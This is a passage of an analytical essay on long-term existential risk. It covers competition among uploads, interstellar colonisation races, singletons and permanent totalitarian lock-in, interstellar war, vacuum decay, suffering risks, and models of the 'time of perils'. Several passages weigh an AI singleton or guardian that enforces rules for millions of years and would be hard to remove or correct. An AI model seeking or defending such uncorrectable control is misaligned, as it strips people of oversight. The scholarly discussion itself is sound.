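8. If property rights did not hold, more efficient rivals might drive the hobbyists extinct.
9. The only way to prevent this may be to change which traits succeed, for example by taxing everyone who is not a hobbyist.
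10. Every society would have to do so, because one that refused would outcompete the rest.
11. Only a singleton could ensure that. If none forms, and evolution does not happen to favour what people value, the result may be a whimper.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition could ruin a posthuman civilisation. In the first, uploads begin to hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally their personal decisions. Uploads that keep a whole mind gradually lose out because they do for themselves what others hire out more efficiently. The economy ends up full of intricate, intelligent structures, none of which is conscious. In the second, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work to raise some measure of output very slightly.

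People have grown much richer over the past two centuries without this happening. Bostrom thinks that is because human desires have not caught up with modern conditions. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. Uploads that could copy themselves would also be free of the biological limits on reproduction. If an upload and all its copies doubled in number every day, there would be a billion of them after 30 days. No economy could grow that fast for long, even one that spread into space at the speed of light. Unless somebody limited copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, where a mind that spent resources on a hobby might not survive.

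The argument depends mostly on step 5, which says only that valued activities *may* be unproductive. Art and play might survive because they advertise ability, much as a peacock's tail is a sign that the bird is fit enough to support it. Bostrom doubts that anyone should count on this. Much display in nature is for attracting mates, which minds that copy themselves do not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would use fewer resources than a performance. Some wasteful displays also have very little value in themselves, like the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their wealth. These doubts are reasonable, but nobody knows whether an unconscious mind could do all the work of a conscious one with as few resources. If it couldn't, selection would preserve consciousness.

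Hobbyists might also be able to postpone their hobbies until the competition ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, discussed what Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. On this assumption, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives can do everything a ruthless rival does, gather resources just as fast, and create the happy lives at the end. Having a hobby would then be no disadvantage during the competition. This is a good reply to step 5 if the competition ends. If it doesn't, the hobbyists could never stop competing, and they would have to keep caring about happiness through ages in which they did nothing about it.

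Step 7 allows for a milder outcome than the word "outcompete" suggests. Suppose hobbyists and their rivals start with equal wealth, which grows by 0.9% a year for the hobbyists and 1% for the rivals. After about 2,200 years, the hobbyists' share has fallen from a half to a tenth, but they are more than 400 million times richer than when they started. Bostrom would answer that unclaimed resources would mostly go to the faster growers, who would do nothing worthwhile with them. How bad this lost opportunity is depends on how much importance one gives to lives that never begin.

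Bostrom also weakened step 8 himself by pointing out that intelligent minds can make treaties, unlike plants and animals that compete for one habitat. If mind-scanning could prove that a promise was permanent, hobbyists could offer their allegiance to whichever coalition looked likely to win, and its victory would make them safe for good.

Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, doubts that natural selection would govern such minds, since they would have no genes to pass on and no biological drives. His example comes from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where uploads copy themselves and wander the galaxy without any pressure to compete. But selection requires only that minds differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that some kinds multiply faster than others. Ćirković relies on it later in the paper, when he argues that a machine whose goal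 is to make spaceships would defeat one whose goal is to make paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. The result, a universe full of pointless spaceships, would be close to what Bostrom fears.

### The race for empty space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) modelled how this kind of selection would affect settlers spreading between the stars. A ship, which he calls a seed, lands at an "oasis" such as a star and grows a colony, which then launches more seeds. Whoever arrives first owns the oasis, because nobody could easily enforce a claim to an empty star against ships travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light. Settlers have different goals and are free to pursue them. Eventually, only those who move outward at the highest sustainable average speed remain at the frontier, because all the others have fallen behind.

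If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, the number of colonies grows by a factor of *G* = *N*/*A* each generation. At the frontier, *G* must equal 1. If it were higher, some colonies could give up part of their surplus to leave earlier or fly further, and they would become the new frontier. Almost every seed therefore dies, which makes toughness enormously valuable. If a plain seed has one chance in a trillion of surviving, halving the danger at every point of the journey raises this to one in a million, and halving it again to one in a thousand.

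Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. In his model, settlers would leave vast resources behind the frontier that cannot support rapid growth, such as starlight, and very few people would live there. Slower settlers with other values might live well on those resources. By Hanson's figures, a second wave moving at 79% of the speed of the first would reach about half as much space (0.79³ = 0.49). He admits that perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis is that it largely leaves out such waves.

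The model also requires many generations, because selection needs time to work. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with a plan for long-range settlement that takes few generations and modest resources. Competition might have little effect on settlers who followed that plan. However, the plan was not designed for speed, and settlers in a hurry might choose another. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

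Settlers in a race can coordinate more easily if they all want resources for some further purpose. Each of them loses by burning resources to go faster, so a treaty would benefit them all. Carlsmith worries more about what he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They would lose nothing they care about by burning a galaxy to travel 1% faster, so they would gain nothing from a treaty. He used locusts as an example and did not argue that anyone would create them.

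A head start would help against locusts, but only for a while. If slower settlers left a thousand years earlier at half the speed of light, locusts that were 1% faster would overtake them after about 50,000 light years. That would protect much of this galaxy but no others. To stay ahead over a billion light years, the slower settlers would need a head start of about 20 million years, or some way to stop the locusts from setting out.

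### The singleton as a cure

Bostrom first considered preventing ruthlessly efficient minds from arising. Careful checking could eliminate copying errors, but new combinations of modules, or ordinary learning and growth, could still produce such a mind. Some people alive today would also happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. He concluded that the civilisation would have to change the conditions under which minds compete. Banning outsourcing would sacrifice its benefits, so he preferred to tax it and subsidise the kinds of minds people value.

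He gave several reasons for not leaving this to the market. Powerful minds might rob the others, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Hobbyists' own values might change over time. Even if a million people wanted hobbyists to exist in the distant future, each could leave the others to pay for it. No single country could solve the problem, because its taxes would make it less productive than its rivals, and selection would then act between countries instead of within them.

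A singleton, which would have no rivals, could be a world government, an AI, an alliance of powers or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. It would only have to stop efficient, unconscious machines from crowding out everyone else, not eliminate them, since many would be useful. To keep its laws in force across interstellar distances, it could give every settler it sent out a basic desire to obey them and to pass that desire on. Bostrom suggested that it might put off settling space widely until it knew how to do this.

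Evasion would be a problem for a tax on efficient minds. *The past and future of good and evil* argues that foragers enforced norms against dangerous competition, and that selection then favoured people who appeared to keep the norms while conspiring with their allies. If that is right, the tax would favour minds that were good at hiding their efficiency, and the singleton would have to watch them closely. Bostrom ended his 2004 paper by warning that although a singleton would reduce some risks, it might increase the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

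### What would make a regime permanent

Tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, a successor changed course, the subjects rebelled or a foreign army invaded. A regime that ruled everyone would have no foreign enemies, at least no human ones. Posthuman technology could also remove the other causes.

An uploaded ruler would not age and could keep backup copies in widely separated places. Rakić and Ćirković cite Caplan's argument that even biological life extension would help totalitarian governments, by sparing them succession struggles and perhaps by making their populations more conservative and docile.

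Digital copying could keep the regime's aims from drifting. Suppose the regime stores its basic laws in several places, each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a century, and machines correct every copy to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about 1 in 80 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a clever saboteur would try to corrupt many of them at once.

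Rebellion would be harder still. Rakić and Ćirković expect surveillance devices, possibly built with molecular nanotechnology, to eliminate private space. A government could also use genetic screening to keep likely critics out of important positions, and new kinds of neurosurgery to alter its opponents' views. If machines replaced soldiers and police, the government would no longer depend on people who could refuse to carry out its orders.

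A regime has to be extraordinarily stable to last on a cosmic scale. If its chance of falling is 1% a year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk has to be about 1 in 1.4 million. No human institution has been nearly that stable, though none has had these tools.

*Weak point in “most important century”* calls the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years one of the weakest parts of its writer's own series, which argues that this century could be the most important ever. The post describes the main treatment of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy". One difficulty is that perfect copying preserves the words of a law but doesn't determine how to apply them. Over a million years, a constitution would have to be applied to countless cases its founders never imagined, and the rulers could quarrel over any of them. Bostrom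 thought that preventing every dangerous new development might require a completely static society.

A tyranny might accept stagnation, since it would have no rivals to overtake it. A good singleton would have the harder task of keeping its basic laws fixed while leaving people free to change almost everything else. A bad lock-in may therefore be easier to achieve than a good one.

Distance would make either kind harder to maintain. As Ćirković notes in his paper on space colonisation, messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, years or decades to reach nearby stars, and millennia to cross a galaxy. A regime confined to one planetary system could watch everybody, but one that spanned a galaxy would depend on each colony to police itself.

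### Extinction, totalitarianism or better people

Rakić and Ćirković describe the choice as a trilemma between extinction, totalitarianism and moral enhancement. Someone could build a pathogen in a basement laboratory and move the laboratory whenever inspectors approached, so preventing extinction seems to require strong global surveillance and coordination. Both reduce freedom, and together they could lead to a totalitarian state. Rakić and Ćirković regard freedom as part of what makes people human, so they count its loss as an existential harm and reject survival at any cost, which leaves voluntary moral enhancement.

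Rakić and Ćirković use the "god machine", a device that Savulescu and Persson imagined, to show how a measure meant to protect a civilisation could itself ruin it. The machine would remove a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as the wish arose. Nobody would commit the worst crimes, but whoever ran the machine would decide what everyone was allowed to want. Rakić and Ćirković think "police machine" would be a better name, even if an elected government controlled it.

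Their own remedy has a milder version of the same problem, because a government could probably also learn from research into making willing people more moral how to make unwilling people more obedient. The trilemma also omits many intermediate options. Inspecting weapons factories and checking orders for DNA restrict freedom far less than watching everybody all the time. How much surveillance a civilisation needs depends on how many of its members could destroy it and how much of it would survive an attack. If posthuman bodies resisted most pathogens, the basement laboratory would be much less dangerous.

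### War between settled worlds

People could escape a permanent tyranny by settling many stars, since no single regime could easily control or destroy them all. But in 2018 Torres argued that settling space would lead to endless conflict. As Ćirković recounts the argument, settlers would develop into many different posthuman species, each with its own culture, politics and religion. They would have little in common and great power to hurt one another. Torres drew on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people with no common power above them live in a state of war. The civilisations would live in "perpetual anxiety" even between battles.

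Ćirković answers that warfare grew out of biological evolution, and that posthumans would leave behind the aggression and tribal loyalty that evolution produced. Nobody knows whether they would, and the reply overlooks Hobbes's point that fear can also cause war. Two peaceful civilisations could still attack each other out of fear of a first strike, as in Gubrud's arms races. Long communication delays would increase the danger, since each side would know only what the other had been like years before.

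Ćirković is more convincing about the scale of the danger. He accuses Torres of treating a colony on Mars, settlements around nearby stars and an intergalactic civilisation as though they carried the same risks, when the most alarming claims concern the last of these. Torres also imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy. He adds that the process would last tens of millions of years, which would give the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

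However, an attacker could kill the people living in a galaxy without pulling it apart. A civilisation that can send ships between stars can also send projectiles, and a single kilogram travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, as much energy as 100,000 tonnes of TNT.

Whether such attacks would be worthwhile depends on the balance between attack and defence, and Ćirković thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. Attackers would have to carry everything across light years, while defenders could concentrate their forces, would know the terrain, and could destroy the system's planets and other resources if they were about to lose. Attackers could also take any of billions of undefended stars instead. Anyone who wanted to spread a religion or an ideology could do it by radio with far fewer resources.

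This is a strong case against wars of conquest, but a weaker one against wars of extermination, because an attacker who only wants a rival dead needs no supply lines and doesn't mind if the defenders ruin their own planets. The best defence might then be to live in many scattered habitats that are hard to find. A reader who replied to Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and inferred that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by only about 20%. The 80% is a guess, and even if it is right, the inference is doubtful, because a good defence protects stars that people have already settled but not the empty ones that locusts reach first.

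Ćirković also argues that posthumans would become very diverse even if they all stayed on Earth, where their enemies would be within easy reach. If diversity leads to war, Torres's argument is a reason to avoid posthumanity altogether, or to have a government suppress differences by force. Ćirković finds that repugnant, and adds that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. His point about distance is stronger, because hostile neighbours are generally safer several light years apart than on the same planet, provided neither can launch something the other cannot stop.

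### Vacuum decay and hostile aliens

Dispersal protects very well against local disasters. If ten settlements each have a 10% chance of destruction in a given century, and the causes are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10 billion. Ćirković's example of a local disaster is a collision between the solar system and an old neutron star or black hole, which would be hard to detect. Such a collision is very unlikely, but only people living outside the solar system would survive it.

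Vacuum decay could also ruin a posthuman civilisation. Physicists have speculated that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. It could be like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. If something knocked a tiny region into a lower state, that region would convert the space around it. The resulting bubble would tear apart all matter in its path, and because it would spread at the speed of light, no warning could arrive before it.

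Bostrom considered whether a particle accelerator could start this. He thought it seemed impossible under the best theories, and noted that cosmic rays already collide at far higher energy densities than present accelerators reach. But he added that energy density might not be all that matters, and that physicists do experiments because they don't know exactly what will happen. Ćirković is more dismissive, and regards the claim that space is in an unstable state as pure speculation. He would accept man-made risks smaller than the largest natural risk people cannot avoid, which is traditionally that of a lethal asteroid, at about 1 in 100 million a year.

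That may be a sensible rule for current experiments. But a posthuman civilisation might be able to create conditions that never occur in nature, and the evidence from cosmic rays would no longer help. Spreading out could also increase the danger. If a million settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of setting off a collapse, there would be a 63% chance per century that at least one would do so. The reader who favoured defence in space raised a similar worry, that someone with very few resources might be able to destroy everything unless there was policing everywhere. If vacuum decay is possible and fairly easy to cause, it is the best argument for establishing a singleton, and for doing so before settlement goes very far.

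Extreme distance might still offer some protection. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so settlements in sufficiently remote galaxies would eventually lose all contact, as Ćirković mentions. A bubble moving at the speed of light could then never travel between them. But galaxies bound together by gravity would stay within reach, and the others would take an immense time to separate.

Hostile aliens, like vacuum decay, could threaten every settlement. Dispersal would slow them down but would not stop them if they could follow people everywhere. Bostrom thought such an enemy would need much better technology than humanity's descendants had by then. Ćirković accepts that a large technological gap would remove the defender's advantage. Such a gap is unlikely between branches of humanity, which developed from the same starting point, but two species might easily have begun millions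 of years apart.

Staying on Earth would not make humanity safe. Ćirković argues that if interstellar civilisations fight constantly, a humanity confined to Earth would be an easy target. If they are peaceful, humanity might survive in a kind of nature reserve while others settled the galaxy, which Bostrom's definition would count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom was content to leave the problem to future generations, since nobody can do anything about it now. That is fair for defence, but a civilisation that locked itself into a static form or abandoned space would be deciding how well its descendants could face an encounter with another civilisation.

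### Suffering on a vast scale

A civilisation could avoid all these dangers and still contain an enormous amount of misery. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the possibility of suffering on a cosmic scale. A future in which most people flourish while a small minority suffer terribly might not meet Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential catastrophe.

Even a small minority of a spacefaring population could be a very large number of people. Ćirković mentions estimates that 10³⁸ or 10⁴⁶ lives are at stake in space colonisation. If one in a million of 10³⁸ lives were wretched, that would be 10³² people, more than 10²² times as many as are alive today. Torres suggested that settlers could turn planets into computers and run simulations whose billions of conscious inhabitants lived in agony, or fill new worlds with wild animals that starve and eat one another. Torres argued that with so many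 civilisations, somebody would do one of these things.

Ćirković replies that Torres ignores the good simulations, which he says would balance the bad ones even on the most suffering-averse moral theories. He is wrong about the strictest of those theories, on which no amount of happiness for some can make up for the agony of others, but his criticism is fair on almost any other view. He also argues that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth whether or not people leave, and that if humans stay, aliens might settle the worlds they would have settled and treat the inhabitants worse. Both may be true, but the suffering of animals on Earth is no reason to create many more animals elsewhere, and nobody knows whether the aliens exist or what they would be like.

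Counting suffering changes the ranking of the other dangers. A world of unconscious machines is among the worst outcomes for someone who wants the universe full of happy lives, but nobody in it suffers. Bostrom's world of conscious drudges could be much worse than an empty one. Lock-in would matter most, because a cruel regime that lasted for millions of years could cause far more suffering than any disaster that killed everyone quickly. A singleton might be the only authority able to forbid cruel simulations everywhere, but nobody could stop it from running them itself.

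## Does the danger fall once the transition is over?

Tyranny, war or vacuum decay could still ruin a posthuman civilisation, but together they might be far less likely than the disasters people face now. According to the time of perils hypothesis, risk will fall to a very low level once humanity gets through its present dangers. If so, most of the danger lies in the next few centuries. Otherwise, risk will keep accumulating after the transition, and a long posthuman stage could carry more total risk than any earlier stage.

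The time of perils hypothesis takes its name from a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan, which the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, a critique of the hypothesis. Sagan imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some would set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others would perish. Derek Parfit had already explained in 1984 why survival matters so much. He judged a war that kills everyone to be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) combined the two ideas and put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

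None of this involves posthumanity. People might end the time of perils through disarmament and better laboratory security, without enhancing anyone. They might also become posthuman by Bostrom's definition, by curing ageing, and remain in as much danger as before.

### Why the risk might fall

Sagan thought the danger came from people becoming powerful without becoming equally wise, so it should shrink as wisdom catches up. Ord likewise compares humanity to a young person, and expects it to grow more prudent, patient and united. Sagan also thought every surviving civilisation would have to settle space, since a single disaster can destroy a species that lives on one planet.

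Carl Shulman gives a more concrete case, which an entry on the EA Forum quotes. He expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries, for seven reasons:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation will protect them from disease.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production will let industry regrow after a disruption.
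- Settlements in space will survive disasters on Earth.
- AI systems that share human goals will block those that do not.
- Advanced technology will make policies stable, for example by letting the same AI police enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

The last two reasons are close to an argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence people could trust, or a singleton that controlled one, might guard against all the other dangers at once.

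### How early and how steep the fall must be

Thorstad uses a model that he credits to Ord to show how much depends on such a fall. Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value *v*, that each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that nothing of value happens afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

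If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose people cut this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If a century is worth *v*, surviving this one is worth *v*/*r*, counting both this century and what may follow. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more danger, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

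Thorstad uses "pessimist" to mean someone who thinks the risk this century is very high. Even if each century is better than the last by the same amount, a pessimist who expects the risk to stay high should value a one-tenth cut in this century's risk less than an optimist does. The gain is *fv*/*r*, where *f* is the fraction of the risk removed, *v* is the value of this century and *r* is the risk per century. The cut is therefore worth half a century at a risk of 20%, and 50 centuries at 0.2%.

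The time of perils changes this. Let the high risk *r* last for *N* centuries and then drop to *q* for ever. The gain becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period and cannot exceed *fv*. The second is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future. If *r* is 0.2, *f* is 0.1, *N* is 2 and *q* is 0.0001, the first term is 0.036*v* and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999*v*, or almost exactly 160*v*. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead of two, the total gain drops to about 3*v*. If the risk never falls, the total gain is 0.1*v*.

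| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

(In the text of his paper Thorstad pairs the gain of 160*v* with a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give 16*v* at that level.)

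The danger has to fall early because each further dangerous century gives humanity another chance to die out. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, about a 1.2% chance of surviving twenty and a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. Making this century safer achieves little if one of the next nineteen will almost certainly be fatal. The danger also has to fall steeply because the remaining risk determines how long the safe future lasts, which is on average about 100 centuries at 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. Even with a drop from 20% to 1%, the gain would be only 1.6*v*.

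Even a risk of 0.01% a century is too high for the very long futures that some writers imagine. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad calculates that just a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years would require a risk below about two in a million each century.

Pessimism strengthens the case for reducing existential risk when the time of perils is short, although Thorstad concludes that it generally weakens the case. If the danger lasts two centuries (*N* = 2) and the later risk is 0.01%, the same one-tenth cut is worth about 20*v* when the present risk *r* is 2%, and 160*v* when it is 20%. The gain keeps rising until *r* reaches roughly 1/*N*, which is 50% here.

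The model also assumes that a safety measure works for one century and then stops. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to measures of any duration and to risks that change from year to year. If the danger lasts 20 centuries and a treaty cuts the risk by a tenth in all of them, the gain is about 74*v*, compared with 3*v* if the treaty works for only one century.

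### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks the usual arguments fall far short of justifying a drop in risk from 20% to 0.01%, which is a 2,000-fold reduction. He finds that Sagan and Ord hardly explain what wisdom would consist of, why it should grow quickly or how it would remove the danger. He takes unity as an example. In a united world, a government that now serves 5% of humanity would be responsible for twenty times as many people. That might make it care twenty times as much about existential risk, which is far less than the pessimist needs. For China and India, which each have over 15% of the world's population, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

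This is a fair complaint about missing detail, but improvements can multiply. If better government cut the risk by a factor of 20, and medicine and arms control each cut what remained by a factor of 10, together they would cut it by a factor of 2,000, provided that each acted on all the main dangers. Thorstad allows that several virtues together might be enough, but replies that nobody has made the case for this.

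Settling space would mostly protect people from natural disasters. Ord puts the existential risk from these at 1 in 10,000 this century and the total existential risk at 1 in 6, so removing every natural risk would barely change the total. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could conquer the Earth and then fail against a few colonists on Mars. His argument is weaker for disease, because months of travel would act as a quarantine unless a pathogen stayed hidden for longer. Settlements many light years apart would be much better protected, but building them would take millennia, and with an existential risk of 20% a century, a catastrophe would probably happen first.

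His most general objection applies to Shulman's list as well. Pessimists think the risk is high today because new technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Future technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Protective technology can be dangerous too. Ord, for example, opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, because people would be more likely to steer one towards the Earth than away from it. Shulman's cheap local production has a similar drawback, since factories that can rebuild an economy anywhere can also make the weapons that Gubrud feared.

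In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since a superintelligent guardian is the most likely way for the risk to fall both soon and steeply. In an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In the later paper he claims only that it is not well supported. His arguments can't show more than that unless he also answers the argument from AI.

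That case has its own difficulties. People would first have to survive the creation of the guardian. It would then have to be extremely reliable, because even a failure rate of 0.01% a century would give it only a 50% chance of lasting about 690,000 years. A system so hard to remove would also be hard to correct if it enforced the wrong rules.

### Risks that do not come back

A constant risk per century is a poor description of a transition. Suppose a technology carries a 20% risk when people first develop it and none afterwards, and has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in any given century. The risk this century is 2%. If that rate were constant, humanity would have an even chance of lasting 34 centuries and no chance of lasting for ever. But because the risk ends after the technology is first developed, humanity's chance of surviving it permanently is 80%, however long the technology takes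 to arrive. It is then more useful to ask how dangerous the transition is than in which century the risk will become low.

This partly answers Thorstad's general objection. New technology may cause today's risk without raising the risk permanently, because the danger may lie in the first encounter with it. But calling something a transition does not prove that its danger will end, and the danger from nuclear weapons has not ended. AI better fits the description of a danger that ends with the transition, except for the risk of gradual disempowerment.

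One transition may also follow another. McAleese expected that a long delay to AI would eventually become unwise, because somebody might build another dangerous technology in the meantime, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. The total risk would stay low only if the dangerous inventions ran out or an early one made the later ones safe.

Uncertainty gives a different reason to take the hypothesis seriously. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after two centuries, and that otherwise it stays at 20% for ever. The expected gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth is 0.1 × 160*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v*, or about 16*v*, which is 160 times what it would be if the fall were impossible. Thorstad could answer that the value of 16 centuries is not astronomical, although the gain would be much larger if later centuries were better than this one. To dismiss the possibility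 altogether, he would need to be almost certain that the risk will not fall early and steeply, and the weakness of the arguments for such a fall does not justify that certainty. But this reply concerns what is worth doing, and does not make the fall any more likely.

Survival would be evidence about the risk. For example, people today might think it equally likely that the true risk is 20% per century forever and that it is 0.01%, which gives an average estimate of 10%. If humanity were still alive after ten centuries, the probability that the true risk is 20% would have fallen from 50% to about 10%, and the average estimate would have fallen to 2%. The estimate would have fallen because the survivors had learned that the world had probably been safe all along, not because it had become safer. Long-term forecasts that apply today's average estimate to every future century ignore this, and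 so underestimate the chance of distant survival.

### Would richer people buy more safety?

Economists have suggested why the danger could fall even if people grow no wiser. In some countries, pollution rose as people escaped poverty and fell once they were rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. In a first model from 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk could follow the same path. In the model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers from making consumer goods to making the world safer.

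Thorstad considered this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objected that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from technology itself. The newer version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely meets this objection. Let *A* be the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and let *x* be the share of this that they choose to consume. A lower *x* could mean paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky way of making things. Consumption *C* and the hazard rate *δ* are then

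*C* = *Ax* and *δ* = *kA*^*α* *x*^*β*, with *β* greater than both *α* and 1,

where *k* is a constant. New technology always raises the hazard rate unless people give something up.

The best policy balances the benefit of consuming slightly more against the extra chance of losing the future. If *V* is the value of that future and *u*′(*C*) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption, the two balance when *δ* = *C* × *u*′(*C*) ÷ (*βV*). While people are poor, the best policy is to consume everything, so *x* is 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later they begin to give up some consumption for safety. If the benefit of one more unit falls as 1/*C*², each doubling of consumption halves the hazard rate, even if *V* stays the same. If it falls only as 1/*C*, the hazard rate can drop no faster than *V* rises, which may be too slow to save them.

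For example, suppose *α* is 1, *β* is 2, technology improves by 2% a year, and the hazard rate is 0.2% a year when the sacrifices begin. Under the 1/*C*² rule, the hazard rate then falls by about 0.67% a year. The total hazard over all future time is 0.3, which gives humanity a 74% chance (e^(−0.3)) of never destroying itself.

The sacrifice is large. After a century people would consume only about a quarter of what their technology allowed, though still nearly twice as much as at the start. Ord has complained that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

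The main weakness is the assumption that somebody chooses the best policy for the whole world, a criticism Shulman made of the first model in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Getting richer can give people a motive for safety, but it does not give them a way to act together, and each government would rather leave the sacrifices to others. If every government counted only a twentieth of what humanity stands to lose, and everything else in the example stayed the same, sacrifices would begin 75 years later and the chance of survival would drop from 74% to about 18%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI might underestimate the danger if its values became fixed before anyone realised that consumption raised the risk.

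In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when people should continue the rapid progress of AI and when they should stop. Notes on his Markus Academy (2023) lecture explain the simplest model, in which a planner chooses how many years to use AI. More years bring more consumption and a greater chance of extinction. If AI raises consumption by *g* a year and carries an annual risk *δ*, the planner picks the number of years, *T*, that maximises

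e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

the chance of survival multiplied by the benefit of the resulting consumption.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow at *g* = 10% a year, the annual risk of extinction is *δ* = 1%, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If the benefit of extra consumption falls as 1/*C*, the planner should run AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If it falls as 1/*C*², the planner should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a risk of about 4%. How long to run AI therefore depends heavily on how much people value extra consumption once they are comfortable, which is hard to measure at incomes nobody has ever had.

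In this model the danger ends because people halt technological progress, which the model assumes is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to that assumption in their 2025 revision, because risky technology already exists and further progress may be the way to deal with it. They had argued earlier that even returning to the world of 1924 would only mean living through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* thought instead that if growth halted for 1,000 years, the hazard rate would drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Halting progress does prevent new transition risks, as the commenter expected, but it leaves existing state risks in place, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue.

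### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom proposes a reason why invention might never become safe by itself. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, cities might not have lasted long.

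Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a technology that could devastate civilisation. Bostrom counts harm far short of extinction as devastation, so his hypothesis could be true even if no single invention would kill everyone.

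This is hard to reconcile with the economists' optimism. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, as technology *A* improves, the hazard rate stays constant only if consumption changes in proportion to *A*^(1 − *α*/*β*). They assume that *β* is greater than *α*, so consumption can keep growing. If *α* were 3 and *β* were 2, people would have to cut their consumption by 29% with each doubling of technology to stay as safe as before. A black ball is an extreme case, in which no ordinary spending on safety makes up for what a single person can do. The past is weak evidence about which assumption is right, because it includes only the technologies people have already discovered.

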